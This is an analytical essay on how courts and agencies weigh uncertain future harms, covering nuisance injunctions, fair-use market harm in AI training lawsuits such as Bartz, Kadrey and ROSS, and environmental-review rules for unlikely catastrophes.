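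In the English case *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer that needed clean river water sued to stop a chemical company from piling up waste near the river upstream. Within a few years the heap would begin to leak a noxious liquid, and the leak would last for decades. Mr Justice Pearson required proof of imminent danger and of very substantial damage. If the danger was not imminent, the plaintiff had to show that he would be unable to protect himself when the damage came. Pearson dismissed the claim because the company could keep the liquid out of the river with due care, and because chemists might first find a way to make it harmless. He left the manufacturer free to sue again if the danger became imminent.

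Waiting made sense in that case because the manufacturer could watch the heap and return to court. It would make less sense if the danger were an explosion, which may give no warning.

In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court acted before the predicted harm had occurred. A company had opened a landfill for toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine, with permits from state regulators. The village's experts testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape, and that some of the chemicals could react and explode. The company's experts disagreed. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste. The Supreme Court upheld the order. It found it "highly probable" that the site would cause substantial injury, and said that a court need not wait for the injury to happen. Geologists later found that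 chemicals had moved through the soil at least 100 times faster than the permit applications had predicted.

Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought "highly probable" was too strict as a general rule. He would have required a lower probability when the possible harm is severe and a higher one when it is mild. Otherwise, he argued, someone engaged in a potentially catastrophic activity could continue until a whole community was on the brink of disaster. This is close to the logic of the action threshold, but Ryan wrote only for himself and gave no method for deciding how far to lower the required probability.

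*Reserve Mining v. EPA*, which the federal Eighth Circuit decided in 1975, involved weaker evidence of danger. An iron ore plant at Silver Bay, Minnesota, was discharging 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained asbestos-like fibres, which reached the drinking water of Duluth and other towns. Inhaling asbestos causes cancer, but nobody knew whether swallowing these fibres did. The trial judge ordered the plant, which employed about 3,000 people, to close immediately. The appeals court suspended that order two days later.

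In its final ruling, the Eighth Circuit could not say that harm was more likely than not. It still ordered the company to end the discharge, because the federal water pollution law covered discharges "endangering" health, and "a reasonable medical concern" about the fibres was enough to meet that standard. But the court gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land, because the danger was uncertain and closure would hurt the workers and the region.

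The discharge did not end until 1980. Duluth built a plant to filter its water in the meantime, which reduced the harm that waiting could cause. Early studies found no clear rise in cancer there, although cancers caused by asbestos can take decades to appear. The slower order avoided an unnecessary shutdown if the danger was not real, but it meant some residents drank the fibres for longer than necessary if it was.

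### When a risk justifies a lawsuit but not a ban

The alfalfa farmers mentioned in *Clapper* established their right to sue in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), but the Supreme Court overturned much of the order they had won from a trial judge. The Department of Agriculture had approved alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup, without first preparing an environmental impact statement. Farmers who grew conventional alfalfa feared that bees would carry the engineered gene into their crops. The trial judge had cancelled the approval. He had also banned almost all new planting nationwide and barred the department from allowing even limited planting until it finished the statement.

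The Supreme Court struck down both bans 7–1. Justice Alito reasoned that the department might allow planting only in places far from conventional alfalfa, where the risk could be tiny, and that the farmers could sue if it did. The farmers had standing to challenge the approval because unrestricted planting posed a substantial risk to them, but to get a ban on even limited planting, they needed evidence that it would probably cause irreparable harm.

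Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that contamination had already occurred and that the trial judge had reason to doubt whether the department could enforce such limits. The farmers kept some protection because the cancellation of the approval remained in force. The department finished its statement and approved the alfalfa without restrictions in 2011.

### Conditions, bonds and second looks

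A judge who is unsure can often order a precaution instead of banning the activity or doing nothing. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant could cut the chance of an explosion from 2% to 0.5% by lowering the pressure in its tanks, at an irrecoverable cost of $5 million. This would avert an expected $75 million of harm. By Posner's formula, the precaution is worth ordering if the neighbours' chance of winning exceeds 5/80, or about 6%, compared with 29% for closing the plant.

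The case for closing the plant is also weaker when the judge can order lower pressure instead. Closure would avert $25 million more in expected harm than lowering the pressure, but it would cost $35 million more, so it is worth ordering only if the neighbours' chance of winning exceeds 58%. If their chance is 40%, the judge should order the lower pressure and leave the plant open. Breyer found this comparison missing in the sonar case, where the Navy continued its exercises under the four conditions it had accepted.

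Conditions work only if somebody checks that the defendant is following them. Judges can require the defendant to keep records or admit inspectors, but a court has no staff of engineers to interpret the records or the inspectors' findings.

Time limits reduce the harm a mistaken order can do. If a federal judge issues an emergency restraining order without hearing the other side, it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to a longer one. A preliminary injunction has no fixed time limit and can last for years if the case moves slowly.

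Federal rules also generally require a plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the order was wrong. This lowers Hd, because a loss that the defendant can recover is not irreparable. But few neighbours could post a $40 million bond, so requiring one would keep most of them from getting an order. Judges therefore often ask for only a token sum from groups that sue in the public interest, which leaves the defendant to bear most of the loss if the order was wrong.

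Judges can change a preliminary injunction as evidence arrives, but an appeals court normally considers only the evidence that the trial judge had. In the Social Security case, the government admitted after the oral argument on appeal that DOGE staff had used an unauthorised outside server to share data and might have agreed to give some to a political group. The Fourth Circuit then cancelled the injunction, and three of its judges reasoned that money or a later order to destroy the data could repair the harm. Those three called the government's admissions alarming, but left them for the trial judge to consider.

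In the sonar case, the appeals court had similarly said that the Navy could return to court if the conditions actually left it unable to train its forces. Roberts rejected this in *Winter* because "by then it may be too late". NRDC could have made the same argument against waiting for someone to find an injured whale.

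## How do copyright courts judge future market harm?

American copyright cases often require judges to forecast sales, sometimes in markets that don't exist yet. Copying a protected work without permission normally infringes its copyright, but the law excuses some copying, such as quoting a novel in a review, as *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's value or potential market. Under the first factor, judges tend to favor a *transformative* use, one that adds something new or serves a different purpose. Under the *fourth factor*, they have to forecast both the damage the defendant's copying will do and the damage that would follow if many other people did the same thing.

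### The studios and the video recorder

The Supreme Court set the test for these forecasts in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios* (1984). Universal and Disney had sued Sony because people were using its Betamax, an early home video recorder, to record films and programmes from television. Most recorded a programme to watch once, at a more convenient time. The Court held, 5–4, that recording for this purpose was fair use and that Sony could go on selling the machines.

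Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that copyright owners need not prove that harm has occurred or is certain to occur. If the copying is non-commercial, they must show that "some meaningful likelihood of future harm" is more likely than not to exist. Like the rules on dangerous patients, this test combines a standard of proof with a risk threshold. The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, and the risk threshold sounds lower than 50%, though the Court gave no figure.

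The studios still failed to prove future harm. They had predicted that people who recorded programmes would not be counted in the ratings that set advertising prices, that live audiences would shrink, and that fewer people would watch reruns or go to the cinema. The trial judge found that ratings companies could already count people who recorded, and that the prediction about live audiences had no factual basis. He called the harm "speculative and, at best, minimal". The studios' own experts had conceded that recording programmes to watch later would not do much harm.

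The industry made more dramatic predictions outside court. Jack Valenti, the studios' chief lobbyist, told Congress in 1982 that the video recorder was to film producers "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone". But the studios soon began selling films on tape, and by the late 1980s they earned more from home video than from cinema tickets. Valenti had focused on the threat to the studios' existing business and overlooked the potential market for films on tape.

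The studios' later success with video supports the Court's reasoning less than it appears to, because the money came from pre-recorded tapes and the Court had assessed home recording. Copyright owners' later warnings about new technology were also better founded. American revenue from recorded music fell by about half in the 15 years after the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, although economists disagree about how much of the fall file sharing caused.

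Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that even probable harm may be impossible to prove "where the effect of a new technology is speculative". For copying that produces nothing new, he would have required only a "reasonable possibility" of harm. He worried that otherwise the lack of a track record would always favour the new technology. The studios would have won under his test, and unless they had agreed to license the video recorder, the law would have restricted it because of a feared harm that did not occur.

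### Who loses when nobody has evidence?

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court had to decide what to do when neither side has evidence about a market. The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". An appeals court had presumed market harm because the group was selling the parody. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption, reasoning that a parody is unlikely to replace the original and that sales lost because the parody ridicules the original do not count as harm under copyright law.

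A rap parody might still reduce demand for an ordinary rap version of the song, which Orbison's publisher could have licensed. Neither side had offered evidence about that. The Court held that fair use is a defence, so the defendant bears the burden of proof, and 2 Live Crew could not use "a silent record" to win without a trial. The two sides later settled.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, went further in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, had scanned printed books and lent the digital copies for free. Its experts compared sales and library loans and found no measurable harm to the publishers. The publishers won without producing any figures of their own. The court found the Archive's studies unconvincing and thought it obvious that free copies of whole books would displace paid ones if the practice spread.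 It could readily infer this harm because a scanned book is a near-perfect substitute for the same book from the publisher.

### Counting fees that nobody paid

A copyright owner can always claim to have lost the fee that the copier did not pay. Suppose a company copies 1,000 articles that it could have licensed for $10 each. If the copying was fair use, the company needed no licence and the publisher lost nothing. So a judge who counts the $10,000 in unpaid fees as harm when deciding whether the copying was fair use has already assumed that it was not. Lawyers call this the *circularity* problem.

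The Second Circuit offered a partial solution in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), where researchers at Texaco, an oil company, had photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Texaco lost partly because it could have bought photocopying licences from the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells them for many publishers.

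The judge must then predict which markets are likely to develop, and that prediction can be self-fulfilling. Companies that expect to lose in court buy licences, which become evidence of a market, but if companies expect to win, they copy for free and the market never forms. Licensing deals therefore show that some companies will pay, but some of them may be paying to avoid a lawsuit.

### Flooding the market

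AI companies train their models on very large numbers of books and articles, and most of the models' output does not copy any one of them. Under the theory of *market dilution*, this output can still damage the market for those works by flooding it with competing material. Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about the theory in rulings issued within two days of each other in June 2025.

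In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup rejected the argument that training would harm them by producing a flood of competing books. He compared it to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and wrote that copyright law does not protect authors from competition. He also refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, and held that training was fair use. He ruled against Anthropic only on the pirated copies of books it had collected and kept. The company settled that claim for $1.5 billion, and the court gave its final approval in July 2026 (Mills 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). The settlement paid for past downloading and required no forecast of book sales.

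Judge Vince Chhabria took the opposite view of dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was a bad one, because a schoolchild cannot produce countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the time a person would normally need. He expected that dilution would often be enough for copyright owners to win, and he worried more about beginners than about famous authors, whose readers look for them by name.

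Meta won anyway. The authors had concentrated on two other arguments, which Chhabria called "clear losers". They said that Llama could reproduce their text, but Meta's expert could not get it to produce more than about 50 words of any of their books, even with prompts meant to extract memorised passages. They also said they had lost fees for training licences. Chhabria dismissed this argument as circular because he considered the training transformative.

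On dilution, Meta submitted an economist's analysis that found Llama's release had no effect on sales of the authors' books. The authors submitted no evidence about how Llama's present or future output would affect their market. Chhabria wrote that they had "failed to develop a record in support of the right" argument, and that any real evidence of dilution would have sent the question to a jury.

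Meta bore the burden of proof, as 2 Live Crew had, but this time the record included some evidence that there was no harm. Once Meta had produced it, the authors needed some evidence in reply. That rule alone cannot explain the result, since the Internet Archive also produced studies that found no harm, and it lost to publishers who had produced no studies of their own. Judges need little data when a harm seems obvious to them and much more when it is unfamiliar. This is understandable, but it puts people who fear a new kind of harm at a disadvantage even when the other side formally bears the burden.

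Meta's study was also weak evidence about the future, because it measured past sales and the dilution theory concerns what happens as models improve and more people publish AI-written books. Even a study of current sales could easily miss the effect. Suppose AI-written romance novels take 50,000 sales a year from human authors. If novels from a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have taken 40,000 of those sales anyway, the unlicensed copying is responsible for the other 10,000. Divided among 5,000 authors, that is two lost sales each, too few to detect in any one author's figures.

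To prove dilution, a plaintiff would therefore need sales data for a whole genre, an estimate of how many AI-written books replace human ones, and a comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the disputed books. The AI company is much better placed to make that comparison because it controls the model and the training data. As in *Clapper*, the other side holds some of the evidence the plaintiffs need, but copyright plaintiffs can at least ask a court to order the company to produce it.

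The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, backed the dilution theory in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025, a few weeks before the two rulings. The Office acknowledged that it was entering "uncharted territory", but pointed out that the statute refers to any "effect" on a potential market. It gave the example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels reducing sales of the human-written ones that the AI was trained on. It also thought that lost training fees should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Courts do not have to follow the report. The Office had reviewed thousands of public comments, not a trial record, so the report gives reasons to allow the theory but little evidence of how large the harm is.

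### A search engine trained on Westlaw

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training. The case concerned ROSS Intelligence, which had built a search engine that answered lawyers' plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. To train the system, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with good and bad answers. They based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service.

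The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled on the fourth factor twice. In 2023 he left it to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters would ever use its headnotes to train AI or sell them for that purpose. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters without a trial. He called the potential market for "data to train legal AIs" "obvious" (quoted in Sookman 2025). The lack of evidence now counted against ROSS, which had not shown that it wasn't building a substitute for Westlaw or that no market for training data could exist, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

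A defendant can rarely prove that a market will not develop. If the burden of proof covers every market a copyright owner can imagine, the defendant loses on the fourth factor before anyone has offered evidence. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025) criticised Judge Bibas for treating the fourth factor as more important than the others. But Sag thought the judge's conclusion on that factor might be reasonable, because ROSS plainly intended to compete with Westlaw.

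On appeal, the parties disagreed about how to define the market. In its brief, Thomson Reuters (2025) claimed that ROSS had created a substitute for Westlaw and had harmed markets for training material and for licences. ROSS Intelligence (2025) denied harming any existing or potential market for headnotes. At the oral argument in June 2026, its lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026) that nobody buys a single headnote. He was probably right, but people do pay for access to Westlaw, which includes the headnotes.

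According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, ROSS also argued that no market for training data existed because it was the only company that had used headnotes for AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the data did have a price, since ROSS had asked for a licence, been refused, and then paid a third party for training material. The judges asked whether the analysis should depend on the burden of proof at all.

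In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the judges had less need to predict future harm because the record contained evidence of direct competition. ROSS had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and upheld the ruling against ROSS. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court decided the fourth fair use factor, market effect, for Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's market.

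According to Mills, the court also found that the market for headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing", and did not treat the lack of licences to outsiders as proof that no market existed. Thomson Reuters was already using the headnotes to train its own AI search tools, so the market was more than hypothetical. But the court also relied on ROSS having copied for much the same purpose as Westlaw and in order to compete with it, so Mills overstates the ruling in concluding that an emerging licensing market is enough to defeat fair use.

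This difference in purpose also explains how the Third Circuit could count a training market that Alsup and Chhabria had refused to count. Both judges had found the training highly transformative, and they reasoned that copyright owners have no right to fees for such uses. Brinsa reports that the Third Circuit considered ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". A judge's view of the first factor can therefore determine which losses count under the fourth, before anyone estimates their size.

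Weak evidence of market harm had helped a defendant in the same court months earlier. In April 2026 the Third Circuit refused to assume much harm from UpCodes, a website that had posted privately written technical standards after governments made them part of the law. According to a later brief by Thomson Reuters (2026), the court found the copying probably fair because it had a different purpose and was barely commercial, and because evidence of market harm was "scant". Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS was different because it had copied editors' work to build a rival product.

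ROSS closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, so a win in 2026 would have come too late to save the business. Even an unproved claim of future harm can stop an activity if the defendant can't afford to litigate until the court rules.

### The dispute over dilution in New York

ROSS's system wrote nothing of its own, so the Third Circuit did not have to decide whether market dilution counts. That question is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, in lawsuits that authors, publishers and news organisations, including the *New York Times*, have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies have asked him to rule for them without a trial. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports 56 briefs from outside groups, with 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 supporting the companies and eight supporting neither. At least 44 of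 the briefs discuss dilution.

The Association of American Publishers warned that large numbers of AI-generated books built on its members' works could reduce the members' revenue and make their books harder to find. Unions in the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee who had predicted that genre fiction authors would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the company's models improved. This prediction is better evidence than a plaintiff's, because an employee of the defendant had no reason to exaggerate the harm to help authors. But it is one person's prediction, and it doesn't estimate lost sales.

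On the other side, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that *Bridgerton*'s author has no right to block competing romances that do not copy hers. Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, called dilution "ordinary competition" and warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A human novelist who learns the genre by reading *Bridgerton* also adds to the competition, so the plaintiffs need a principled reason to treat a machine differently. They can answer that the AI company made copies of the books, and that the fourth factor has always included what would happen if copying became widespread. This is reasonable, but it does not settle how much of the competition results from the copying.

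The plaintiffs have more evidence for lost licence fees. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argued in its brief that robust markets for AI training licences already exist. It cited deals such as the *New York Times*'s 2025 agreement with Amazon and OpenAI's own agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells such licences and so has an interest in the outcome, expects each new agreement to make it harder for defendants to prove that no market exists. But the deals do not remove the circularity problem if Stein finds the training transformative.

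Stein must follow the Second Circuit's earlier decisions, which do not all favor the same side. *Hachette* helps the plaintiffs because the court put the burden on the defendant and inferred harm without figures from the publishers. But in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool that displayed short extracts. It acknowledged that the extracts would cost authors some sales, but held that fair use fails only if the effect on the market is "meaningful or significant". If Stein applies that threshold to dilution, the plaintiffs will need to estimate how large the dilution is, as well as plausibly explain how it happens.

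### Why lost sales are easier to judge than a catastrophe

In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria accepted the plaintiffs' theory of harm through his own reasoning rather than their arguments, but they lost because they had no evidence for it. People who warn of harm from a new technology can likewise convince others that the harm is possible and still lack evidence for it. In a copyright case, though, this failure is seldom final. Chhabria pointed out that his ruling bound only the thirteen authors who had sued. Other authors could bring cases with better evidence, and each further year of book sales would provide some.

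Money can also repair most mistakes about market harm. If a court wrongly allows copying for several years, a later court can award damages, and the *Bartz* settlement came to roughly $3,000 per book. This makes waiting for evidence less risky. Damages would not repair some losses, such as the later books a new author never wrote after giving up because nobody could find the first one.

A catastrophe that kills many people would be irreparable, and if it has never happened before, experts have no annual figures from which to estimate its size. A rule that dismisses claims until someone has measured the harm may work tolerably well for book sales, but for such a catastrophe it would allow action only after the event.

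## How must environmental reviews treat unlikely disasters?

American environmental law deals differently with harm that nobody has measured. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires a federal agency to study the damage a project might do and publish the results before going ahead. The agency may then approve the project anyway. Studying a danger usually costs much less than banning an activity, so under the action threshold a study can make sense at a far lower probability of harm than a ban.

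An agency that plans a major action, such as licensing a reactor, often starts with a short environmental assessment. If it finds the effects will be insignificant, it can stop there. Otherwise it must write an environmental impact statement, in which it compares the project with alternatives and answers public comments. The statement must cover effects that are "reasonably foreseeable". Opponents who think the review is inadequate can ask a judge to set the approval aside until the agency does the review properly, as the alfalfa farmers did, and opponents of a field test of engineered bacteria did in the 1980s.

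### The worst case and its replacement

Agencies often do not know how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, issued a binding rule for this situation. An agency had to obtain any missing information that was essential to its choice, unless the cost was "exorbitant". If it could not get the information, it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was.

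The rule kept agencies from treating an unknown harm as no harm. In 1983, for example, the Fifth Circuit held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse the loss of a tanker's entire cargo when it reviewed a proposed oil port in Galveston Bay.

Two years later the Council on Environmental Quality (1985) proposed to abolish the requirement. It argued that the inquiry had no natural end, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another mishap. It quoted Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, as saying that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". It also objected to a Ninth Circuit ruling that required the Bureau of Land Management to write an analysis assuming that herbicides used on federal forest land caused cancer. The bureau, which wanted to spray the herbicides, said no credible data showed that they could cause cancer at any dose.

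The final rule from the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) required an agency that could not obtain information to say so and explain why the information mattered. The agency also had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible effects using generally accepted scientific methods. Unlikely catastrophes still counted as reasonably foreseeable if the analysis was supported by "credible scientific evidence", was not based on "pure conjecture" and stayed within the "rule of reason", the judges' term for common sense about how far an agency must look.

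This filter tests the evidence for a disaster and sets no minimum probability. The Council suggested a minimum in 1983 but dropped it after critics said it would weaken the study of unlikely but severe harm. Weiss's *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements* describes the new rule as a probability threshold, but the rule's text doesn't support that reading. Still, an official who thinks a disaster is very unlikely may be tempted to call it conjecture. A danger from a new technology can pass the filter without any track record, because the accepted methods include theoretical ones.

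Some critics told the Council that agencies disliked worst-case analysis because it made them admit the harm their favourite projects could do. The Council answered that agencies could not avoid this under the new rule, since they had to report "responsible opposing views" as well as their own. But it refused to make agencies state how probable each effect was, and only encouraged them to do so when they had reliable figures. Readers who learn that a tank could explode can't judge the risk without knowing whether the odds are nearer one in a hundred or one in a million, and the Council could have asked for a range.

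It also said that agencies need not weigh the cost of obtaining missing information against the severity of the harm. This position is hard to defend, because severity largely determines what a study is worth. Suppose a project would bring $50 million in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so the agency should refuse the project if it can learn nothing more. A $20 million study that would settle whether the danger is real is worth funding, because it has a 99% chance of clearing a project worth $50 million. If the disaster would cost only $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million and the agency should go ahead without the study.

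### Uninformed or unwise

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses after the Council repealed the rule that called for them, reasoning that the rule had only written down what courts already required. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington state. The state's game department warned that the resort and the development around it could cut a herd of more than 30,000 mule deer by over half. The Forest Service thought the loss might be 15%. It described the state's view in its environmental impact statement and recommended a permit.

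In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Forest Service's review. Justice Stevens wrote that earlier cases had required agencies to describe environmental effects despite uncertainty, but had never required them to analyze the worst case. He deferred to the new rule because the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons for the change. He added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd, because the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

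The review was still useful because it gave the county early warning of the threat to the deer and a list of possible measures. Most of that threat came from private building outside the forest, which the county could restrict.

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska five weeks before the ruling and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. The law review article *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* calls the timing ironic, since the spill overwhelmed the efforts to contain it. The spill is weaker evidence for worst-case analysis than it seems, because the pipeline operator's emergency plan had already described a spill of roughly that size, but the equipment and crews to deal with one were not ready.

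### Nuclear waste and the missing repository

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, so environmental reviews of nuclear plants have to make predictions that nobody can check for a long time. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up a table of the environmental effects of a reactor's fuel, for use in every licensing decision. The NRC assumed that the government would bury the waste in a salt bed and that nothing would ever leak once the site was sealed. It acknowledged that a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging might let water in, but thought there would probably be no leak. Officials licensing a particular plant could not reconsider that assumption.

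The D.C. Circuit struck down the table because it kept this uncertainty out of licensing decisions. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the NRC had disclosed the uncertainties and had deliberately overestimated other releases in the table. She wrote that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

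Using the most likely outcome as the estimate leaves out unlikely but harmful ones. If there is a 95% chance of no leak and a 5% chance of a leak that costs $20 billion, the expected cost is $1 billion, but the NRC's method gives zero. However, the NRC's staff had modelled the failure of a repository and predicted that contaminated water would do little harm, so the estimate of zero had more support than the assumption of no leak alone would give it.

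The NRC's failed prediction was political. It had expected a repository to be available by 2007–2009, and later by 2025. In 2010, after the government had abandoned its planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the NRC said only that one would be available "when necessary". It also found that spent fuel could stay safely at the plants for 60 years after their licences expired. It based both findings on a short assessment, without writing a full impact statement.

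The D.C. Circuit rejected that assessment in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). As Matos notes in *Thousands of Half-Lives to Go*, the ruling followed the Fukushima disaster. The court held that the NRC had to study what would happen if nobody ever built a repository. It also criticised the NRC for reasoning that future leaks from the cooling pools would be harmless because past leaks had done little damage, when the plants might simply have been lucky.

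The NRC had found that a fire in a cooling pool was very unlikely, but had not examined how much damage it would cause. The court ruled that an agency must consider both probability and consequences, unless the harm is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero. An agency cannot determine whether a risk is significant from its probability alone, because the expected loss also depends on the damage. But the court refused to require a full environmental impact statement for every risk with a probability above zero, because the expected harm might still be trivial.

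The NRC suspended final licensing decisions for about two years while it wrote a full statement, which filled almost 1,300 pages of the court record. The D.C. Circuit upheld the statement in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). The earthquake data covered only about 70% of reactor sites, and the NRC conceded that an accident could do more harm at plants with more people nearby than its figures assumed. The court still found the analysis thorough enough and noted that the NRC would consider alternatives and safety measures when it licensed each plant.

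### Fear and terrorism

Fear of a disaster can do harm even if the disaster never happens. After the 1979 accident at one of the two Three Mile Island reactors in Pennsylvania, the owner wanted to restart the undamaged one. A residents' group said the restart would cause severe distress and physical illness, and that the NRC had to study those effects. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRC did not have to. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the Act protects the physical environment, and that a risk of an accident is not yet a change in it. He also thought agencies could hardly distinguish distress about a danger from distress about a policy. He stressed that the effects of an actual accident were "an entirely different case", and the NRC had studied those.

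The residents' distress may have been genuine, and the ruling lets an agency ignore it. But if fear counted as a harm, a false alarm could frighten people and so force an agency to take it seriously. The majority in *Clapper* had a similar worry about people who spend money to avoid a harm that may not happen.

Two appeals courts later disagreed about whether environmental reviews must consider terrorism. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a local group challenged plans to store spent fuel in casks at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC had refused to consider an attack in its environmental review. It argued that an attack was speculative, that nobody could quantify the risk, that the group was asking for a worst-case analysis, and that a public review was the wrong place for security secrets. The Ninth Circuit rejected all four arguments. It noted that the NRC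 was working hard to protect plants against the same threat it called remote, and that an agency can discuss a risk without putting a number on it. The court also said that secrecy might limit what the NRC published, but did not excuse it from considering an attack.

The Third Circuit took the opposite view in 2009, when New Jersey challenged a 20-year licence renewal for the Oyster Creek plant. Citing *Metropolitan Edison*, the court held that the renewal was not a close enough cause of the harm from an attack, because a terrorist's deliberate act would come between them. That use of the case is doubtful, since Rehnquist had expressly said that it did not cover the effects of a real accident. The court's other reason was better. The NRC had already studied severe accidents and concluded that an attack would do no worse damage, so a separate study would have added little, since nobody could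 estimate the probability of an attack.

The NRC applied the Ninth Circuit's ruling only to plants in that court's territory, so what a review covered depended on the plant's location. For Diablo Canyon, the agency wrote a further assessment and found that an attack would have no significant environmental effect. The Ninth Circuit upheld the assessment in 2011. Much of the agency's reasoning remained secret, so the residents who had won the first case learned little from it.

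### What governs now

The Supreme Court made these reviews harder to challenge in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after a review of more than 3,600 pages. The Court held 8–0 that the board did not have to study the extra drilling at one end of the line or the refining at the other (Buffa, O'Connor et al., *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*, 2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, said that judges should defer to an agency's review (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review*, 2025). He also said that a judge need not always cancel an approval because the review behind it was faulty (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*).

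The other three justices thought existing precedent settled the case, and the law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to disagree about how much has changed. The ruling concerns the effects of separate projects. An oil spill from a derailed train would be an effect of the railway itself, so the board would still have to consider it. But judges will now give agencies more room to decide how much to write about such a spill.

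FindLaw's *§ 40.1502.21 Incomplete or unavailable information* (2025) shows that the 1986 clause on catastrophes was still in force in January 2025. That month President Trump told the Council to propose withdrawing its regulations. The D.C. Circuit had recently said that the Council never had the power to issue binding ones. The Council removed them all in April 2025 and confirmed the removal in January 2026, so no government-wide regulation now governs how agencies treat unlikely catastrophes.

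The Act itself still applies. Since 2023 it has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects without defining the term. Some agencies' own procedures count an effect as reasonably foreseeable if a person of ordinary prudence would take it into account. A prudent person insures a house against fire without expecting one, so this test can cover an improbable disaster if it is bad enough.

Older court decisions also remain in force. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit held that an agency need not "foresee the unforeseeable" but cannot refuse to make forecasts. In 2012 the same court required agencies to consider the probability of a harm together with its consequences. That requirement rests on the Act and earlier cases, so it still applies even though the regulations were withdrawn. After *Seven County*, an agency will probably win in court if it names a disaster and gives sensible reasons for thinking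 it implausible, but it is more likely to lose if it never mentions an obvious one.

### What disclosure costs and achieves

The Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5. Recent final statements averaged 661 pages, although the 1978 regulations called for fewer than 150 in ordinary cases. Agencies have a reason to write too much because opponents can sue over an omission but rarely over excess detail. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for extraordinarily complex projects.

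These figures do not show how much delay the Act causes, since projects also wait for money and other permits. Full statements are also rare. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2014 that they made up less than 1% of environmental reviews.

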